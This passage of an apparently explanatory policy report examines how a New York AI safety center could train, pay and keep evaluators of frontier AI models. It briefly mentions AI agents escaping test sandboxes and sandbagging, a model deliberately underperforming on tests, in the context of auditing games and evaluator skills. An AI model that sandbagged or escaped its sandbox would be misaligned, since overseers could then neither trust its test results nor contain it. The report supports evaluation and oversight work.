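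Mistakes are also normal in evaluation. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected some of the card's health results because it had set up the tests wrongly. In New York, lawyers preparing a case under the RAISE Act might read an evaluator's report, and they would need to know exactly what the evaluator had corrected and why.

### Which skills can a course teach?

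Courses can teach most of the statistics and programming, but evaluators learn to recognize a test that has gone wrong mainly by running tests on real systems. The table separates the two only roughly, since a good course would include some practice.

| Skill | What a course can teach | What takes experience |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the risk | Turning a vague claim into something measurable | Knowing which steps are really difficult for an attacker |
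| Elicitation | Writing instructions, choosing settings and keeping data separate | Noticing that a new model should be doing better |
| Isolation | Networks, permissions and sandboxes | Finding a way out that nobody planned for |
| Grading | Writing criteria and checking an AI grader against people | Recognizing new kinds of cheating |
| Statistics | Almost all of it | Guessing realistic success rates when planning a study |
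| Reporting | Stating methods and uncertainty clearly | Defending a finding when the developer disputes it |

Government employers give a lot of weight to the right-hand column. For a job testing AI models designed for biology, NIST wanted someone who could choose suitable data, build the software, calculate the uncertainty and judge what the results meant for national security. Applicants needed at least a year of specialized experience and could not use their education to qualify. The same rule applied to a research job for which NIST wanted someone who had done rigorous research "from start to finish".

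A degree is still useful, because the research job also required a record of peer-reviewed publications, which most people acquire during or after a doctorate. A certificate from a short course would not have been enough for either position. NIST advertised both under special rules for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates, so it apparently had trouble finding qualified people even when recruiting nationwide.

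Employers also divide the work between scientists and engineers. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 job advertisement, sought scientists who could design experiments and "poke holes in safety claims", and engineers who could build the systems to run those experiments. Both had to be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. This is now a separate skill for evaluators because agents can do much of the routine programming. NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist* (2025), from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, listed evaluating the tests themselves among the duties.

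Students can gain some experience without access to a company's latest model. They can run an open-weight model, tune its instructions, read hundreds of transcripts and compare an AI grader's decisions with those of other students. The British institute has also run auditing games for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), in which one team hides a behavior in a model and another has to find it. Unlike in a real evaluation, someone knows the right answer, so the players can find out what they missed.

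## How can the center train evaluators and keep them?

The center could get its first evaluators fastest by having scientists already in its network practice on real tests and by offering newcomers short paid fellowships. Keeping these evaluators will depend mainly on whether they can get lasting jobs, and neither the state nor the university has promised them any.

### What have the state and the university promised?

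In January, Secunda said the center would help create the "talent pipeline the country needs", according to the Office of Governor Hochul. Binghamton University wrote in its FAQ that the center would create opportunities for postdoctoral fellows and graduate students, that undergraduates could take part in research and programs, and that there was "potential" for more academic programs. In November, the governor's office said the center would "train AI safety experts", Spangler reported. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* describes the task as helping to train "future researchers".

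These phrases could describe very different programs. An AI safety expert might be a state employee who takes a six-month course on judging safety frameworks. A future researcher is more likely to be a doctoral student who spends five years on one problem, such as a theorem about alignment, and never tests a commercial model. Neither phrase refers specifically to evaluators, so the center could keep its promise without training many of them.

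The FAQ doesn't include a curriculum, degree, enrollment target, training budget or start date. Neither do the November news reports or the center's web page, Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research*. Secunda's gift is for the center's operations and research. A doctoral student's pay could count as research, but a taught course would probably need other funding.

Training was a stated aim of the November summit, but no headline on Binghamton University's list of press releases about the center mentions it.

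None of these announcements commits the center, DIGIT or the attorney general to hiring the people the center trains. The attorney general's AI unit was already hiring in November, long before a new program could supply trained evaluators.

### What does Binghamton already teach?

Binghamton has several AI programs for students, all separate from the center. They mostly teach people to use AI sensibly or to study its effects on society.

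The broadest is Advancing AI for the Public Good, a three-year, $900,000 initiative that Binghamton runs with six other SUNY colleges, two of them community colleges. It includes AI Prep for Careers, a free online course that leads to a microcredential, a qualification much smaller than a degree. The course covers AI's basic principles, workplace uses and ethics, according to Binghamton University's *AI for the Public Good*. Shanise Kent, the university's director of workforce development, said students also need critical thinking because AI can produce false information.

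The course should be more than a webinar, since Binghamton University's *Microcredential Policy* generally excludes training that takes only a few hours or days. But the course carries no academic credit and is meant for people who will use AI in almost any career. Someone who finishes it may be better at noticing a wrong answer, but it takes much more skill to design a test that shows how often a model gives wrong answers, or whether it is hiding what it can do.

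The initiative's summer research program is closer to what an evaluator needs. For 2026 the university planned for 14 undergraduates, two from each campus, to work with mentors for ten weeks between 26 May and 1 August. Some projects were to use Empire AI. Each student would receive a $6,000 stipend plus housing and travel, according to Binghamton University. At $84,000 a summer, the stipends alone would total $252,000 over three summers, or 28% of the initiative's budget.

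How much a student learns about evaluation depends on the project. A student who spends ten weeks testing a language model could learn to tune instructions, read transcripts and report an uncertain result. One who trains a model to sort medical images would learn good experimental habits but nothing about dangerous abilities. At the end of the summer, the students present their work to faculty and companies at a symposium, which is useful practice in defending a finding.

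**The first-year research stream** reaches students earlier. In a job advertisement, *Research Assistant Professor, FRI Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Binghamton University sought someone to launch a stream on AI and society in August 2026 or January 2027. About 30 students at a time would take three courses in successive semesters, starting with research methods and ending with independent work in their second year. The university plans to connect the stream with the center.

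The possible topics include bias, accountability and how people make decisions with AI. Studying these could teach students to turn a vague worry into something they can measure, which is one of the harder parts of an evaluation. But the university was open to applicants from fields as different as history, public health and engineering, so whether students learn technical skills, such as how to isolate an AI agent, will depend on who got the job.

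**The Institute for AI and Society**, led by Jeremy Blackburn, is mainly a research institute. 98.1 The Hawk, a local radio station, reported that the institute would give students "hands-on exposure" to new technology, but did not mention a course. The research could still be good training. One Binghamton project uses language models to detect antisemitic content on social media, where Blackburn's group collects billions of data points a year, according to Binghamton University.

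A student on that project has to write criteria for a category that reasonable people disagree about, then check whether a model applies the criteria as a person would. If hateful posts are rare, the student will also have to deal with many false alarms, as evaluators do when they use an AI grader.

As the university describes them, none of these programs teaches students to get the best performance out of a frontier model or to stop an agent from escaping a test. The center would have to add training in both. It could still recruit from the programs. A student who enjoyed the first-year stream might apply for a summer place and later for a doctorate, but nobody seems to have planned such a path.

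### How do evaluators usually learn the work?

Most evaluators enter the field through doctoral study, a short research fellowship or a job, for example at a government institute, where they learn from experienced colleagues. The largest fellowship is probably MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit program based mainly in Berkeley and London that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers.

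| | Doctorate | MATS fellowship | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About five years | 10–12 weeks, usually with 6–12 months more | As long as the job lasts |
| Size | Often one or two new students per professor a year | About 120 fellows per cohort | More than 100 technical staff at Britain's institute in 2025 |
| Cost per person | About $265,000 | About $30,000–$43,000, plus at least $94,000 for an extension | A full salary |
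| Where people go | 71% to industry and 20% to academia in 2022 | 75% work in AI alignment, transparency and security | Some to AI companies, some from them |

**Doctoral study** is the best preparation for inventing new tests. It teaches people to design a study, analyze the results and persuade skeptical experts, and it usually produces the publications that NIST required for its research post. The cost in the table is based on the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships, which pay a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 toward tuition each year. Part of that money pays for research, since doctoral students do much of a university's laboratory work.

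The figures on where graduates go are from Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2024) and cover new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. In 2011, industry and academia each took about 41% of these graduates.

**MATS** is much quicker. According to MATS, its fall 2026 program ran for ten weeks and provided a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. The winter 2027 program offers a total of $19,200 for the stipend and $24,000 for computing. If the monthly computing budget is unchanged, that program lasts three months and the stipend has risen 28%, to $6,400 a month. The increase may reflect how hard organizations are competing for these people.

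After the first ten weeks, more than 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month, according to MATS. A six-month extension costs about $94,000, including computing at the same $8,000 a month. MATS is therefore better understood as a program of about 8 to 15 months, in which the organizers can stop paying early on for people who are not doing well.

Fellows also get a lot of attention from mentors. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's data, reports about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in each cohort. The New York center has more than 80 researchers, but most of them have other jobs and many do not specialize in evaluation, so it probably could not supervise more than a few dozen fellows.

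MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety organizations or research teams. The 75% who work in the field include people at AI companies, and the figure doesn't show how many evaluate models or how much the fellowship helped them. MATS chooses people who are already capable and interested in AI safety, so many might have entered the field anyway. The alumni survey can't settle this, because only 123 people answered it and successful alumni were overrepresented.

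A government institute can teach things that a university cannot, because its staff may test models before release and use confidential information about weapons. They also have to defend their findings to the developers. But these institutes mostly build on training that people received elsewhere. NIST required at least a year of specialized experience for the posts it advertised.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from state governments and universities for up to two years, and can extend the assignment. Under this arrangement, a Binghamton researcher could spend a year at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then return to teach others. The federal government would have to agree, and it might refuse because it opposes New York's AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute might be more willing to host a researcher, but it would have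 to make its own arrangements for a foreign visitor.

A fellowship on the MATS model looks like the best value for the center. Twenty people for three months would cost $864,000 before housing and staff at the winter 2027 rates, or less than 3% of Secunda's gift. Computing accounts for $480,000 of this, and Empire AI could supply some of it, although the center would still have to pay AI companies to run tests on their closed models. The best candidates would already have a doctorate or several years of engineering experience, because three months is enough time to learn evaluation but not to learn to program or do research.

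### When could the first evaluators be ready?

The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and none of these routes will supply any evaluators by then. The table gives rough estimates, assuming the center starts planning now.

| Route | Start | First useful work | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice for affiliated researchers | Early 2027 | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Short fellowship | Summer 2027 | Fall 2027 | 2028, with an extension |
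| New master's degree | Fall 2028 | Summer 2029 | 2030 |
| First-year research stream | Fall 2027 | Summer 2029 | 2031, with a bachelor's degree |
| Doctorate | Fall 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |

A doctoral student who starts in fall 2027 would finish around 2032, more than five years after the law takes effect. Even a fall 2027 start would require moving quickly, because American universities usually take applications for the fall in the preceding December and January. The student could help with tests after about two years, after finishing the required courses.

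The subject may also change before the student graduates. Someone who finished a doctorate in 2026 might have started in fall 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The statistics they learned in their first year are still correct, but few of today's methods for testing AI agents existed then. A doctorate is therefore better for preparing people to develop the methods of the 2030s than for filling posts in 2027.

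A new master's degree would be shorter than a doctorate but would take time to set up, because New York's State Education Department has to approve degree programs and the university would have to hire teachers and recruit students. A noncredit course would avoid most of this delay. Binghamton could use the microcredential format to teach state lawyers and officials how to read an evaluation, which is more realistic than turning them into evaluators.

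The quickest way to get evaluators is to train people who are already scientists. Zhaohan Xi knows how to attack and defend language models and might need only a few months of supervised practice to test a frontier model well. A biologist might need longer to learn the statistics and software, but already knows which laboratory steps are difficult. An engineer who has spent years securing networks could start with the test environments.

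These people need tests to practice on, but the center has not begun testing, so the training and the testing will have to start together. An open-weight model would be the obvious choice for the first exercise, since the center would not need a company's permission. Two teams could evaluate the model separately, compare their results, and work out which team had made a mistake wherever they disagreed. Experienced evaluators from elsewhere should check the work at first, because both teams might make the same error and take their agreement as proof that they were right.

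The slow start might matter less because DIGIT does not have to publish its first annual report until 2028, and much of its work in early 2027 will be registering companies and reading their documents. But a serious incident could happen at any time, and New York would then depend on evaluators trained elsewhere.

### What could evaluators earn elsewhere?

A company can pay several times as much as a public university. Except for the MATS stipend, the figures below are from the mid-2020s, and company pay may have risen since.

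| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, researcher in interpretability | $315,000–$560,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, research posts | £65,000–£145,000 (roughly $85,000–$190,000) |
| US federal government, top of the ordinary scale | About $195,000 |
| Public research university, new computer science professor | A little over $100,000 for nine months |
| MATS, fellow on an extension | About $92,000 |

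SUNY probably pays a new computer science professor about as much as other public research universities do. Professors can often add summer pay from grants and some consulting income, and Binghamton is much cheaper to live in than San Francisco. Even so, the lowest salary in Anthropic's range is about three times a new professor's. Company employees also usually receive shares, which can be worth more than their salaries if the company does well.

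The center could not match this pay for many people. A salary of $315,000 might cost it about $400,000 with benefits. At that rate, Secunda's gift would pay for seven people for ten years, half as many as it would at the $200,000 per person assumed earlier. The center would also find it hard to justify paying a junior evaluator more than their supervising professor.

Besides AI companies, the center competes for some of the same people with DIGIT, the attorney general's new unit, and the outside auditors that six large companies have agreed to hire. If the center's graduates went to either state office, New York would still benefit, so it makes sense for the state to count them as successes. Graduates who join an auditor are a more doubtful case, because the auditor works for the company it examines.

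Britain's institute shows that a government can compete for staff without matching company pay. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior positions. But Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later joined Anthropic. These few prominent moves are little evidence of how often ordinary staff leave.

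The British institute, though, could offer recruits the unusual chance to test leading models before their release and report the findings to ministers. New York's center has no known agreement with a developer, and a good evaluator may care more about such access than about an extra $50,000.

### Will the people it trains leave?

If the center relies on doctoral students, it will probably lose many of them. In a 2008 study by the Council of Graduate Schools, only 57% of American doctoral students finished within ten years. If six out of ten students finish and 70% of those go to industry, ten new students would produce about two graduates who work outside industry, and those two could take jobs in any state.

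This is a serious objection to spending most of the training money on doctorates. Binghamton would pay for years of study, and an AI company would then hire the graduate. But New York has some advantages that might persuade people to stay.

The center's structure can help it keep researchers. Because they work at their home institutions, someone who leaves Binghamton for Columbia or Cornell can remain in the network. A scientist whose spouse works in New York City could move to a member university there and stay in the center. Losing a Binghamton researcher to another New York university therefore matters much less to the state. But it may even make retention harder for Binghamton, which wants to recruit and keep people on its own campus, because more attractive campuses can now offer the same work.

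But home-institution posts mainly help people who already have them. A tenured professor at Cornell was never very likely to leave because of the center. The center will mostly train students and postdoctoral fellows, who have temporary positions and must find another job within a few years. Even the instructor for Binghamton's first-year stream was to have a renewable three-year contract outside the tenure system.

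Access to Empire AI has a similar limitation. It gives academics a reason to choose a university in the consortium over one in another state, but only a weak reason to turn down a frontier AI company, which has much larger computers and its own unreleased models. It also does not tie researchers to the center, because those at the consortium's universities can apply for time on the machine for other projects. If the queue for Beta is long, some may decide the access is of little use.

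Public purpose is harder to measure but may matter most. Some people want to test AI models without working for the companies that sell them, and a state university can let them publish what they find. Others who care just as much about safety may decide they can do more good inside a company, where they can see the model's internal workings and argue for delaying its release. The center will more easily keep the second group if it gets deeper access to models and DIGIT acts on its findings. Idealistic people will have a good reason to leave if companies ignore the center's reports.

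Departures are especially harmful while the group is small, because the people who leave are also the teachers. Suppose the center starts with three experienced evaluators, each evaluator can train two others in a year, and everyone they train can teach the following year. If nobody leaves, the group grows to 9, then 27, then 81. If a third of the group leaves at the end of each year, it grows to only 6, then 12, then 24. Real growth would be slower, since few people can teach after one year and the money would run out, but the effect of losing people would still compound. The center should therefore pay its first few evaluators unusually well.

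Some movement of staff between the center and the companies would be useful. A former evaluator who works at a developer would know what outside testers need and might help them get it. A company employee who joined the center could teach methods that no university has published. But an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on its model. Barring evaluators from joining a developer within a year of evaluating one of its models would reduce this risk but make the center's jobs less attractive, so the center might have to pay people during the waiting period.

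The state could also ask trainees to stay in return for their training. New York already does this with its Excelsior Scholarship, which covers tuition at public colleges. Graduates have to live in the state for as many years as they received the scholarship, or it becomes a loan. The state could require evaluators to work for the center, DIGIT, the attorney general or another public body. A year of work for each year of funding would be reasonable for a fellowship, but it might deter the best doctoral applicants, who can get funding elsewhere without conditions.

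A work obligation also succeeds only if there are jobs that fulfill it. The federal CyberCorps program pays for the cybersecurity degrees of students who agree to work for the government afterward or repay the money. When the federal government cut its hiring in 2025, some graduates could not find a qualifying job and risked large debts. New York would have to fund the evaluators' jobs before asking anyone to commit to them.
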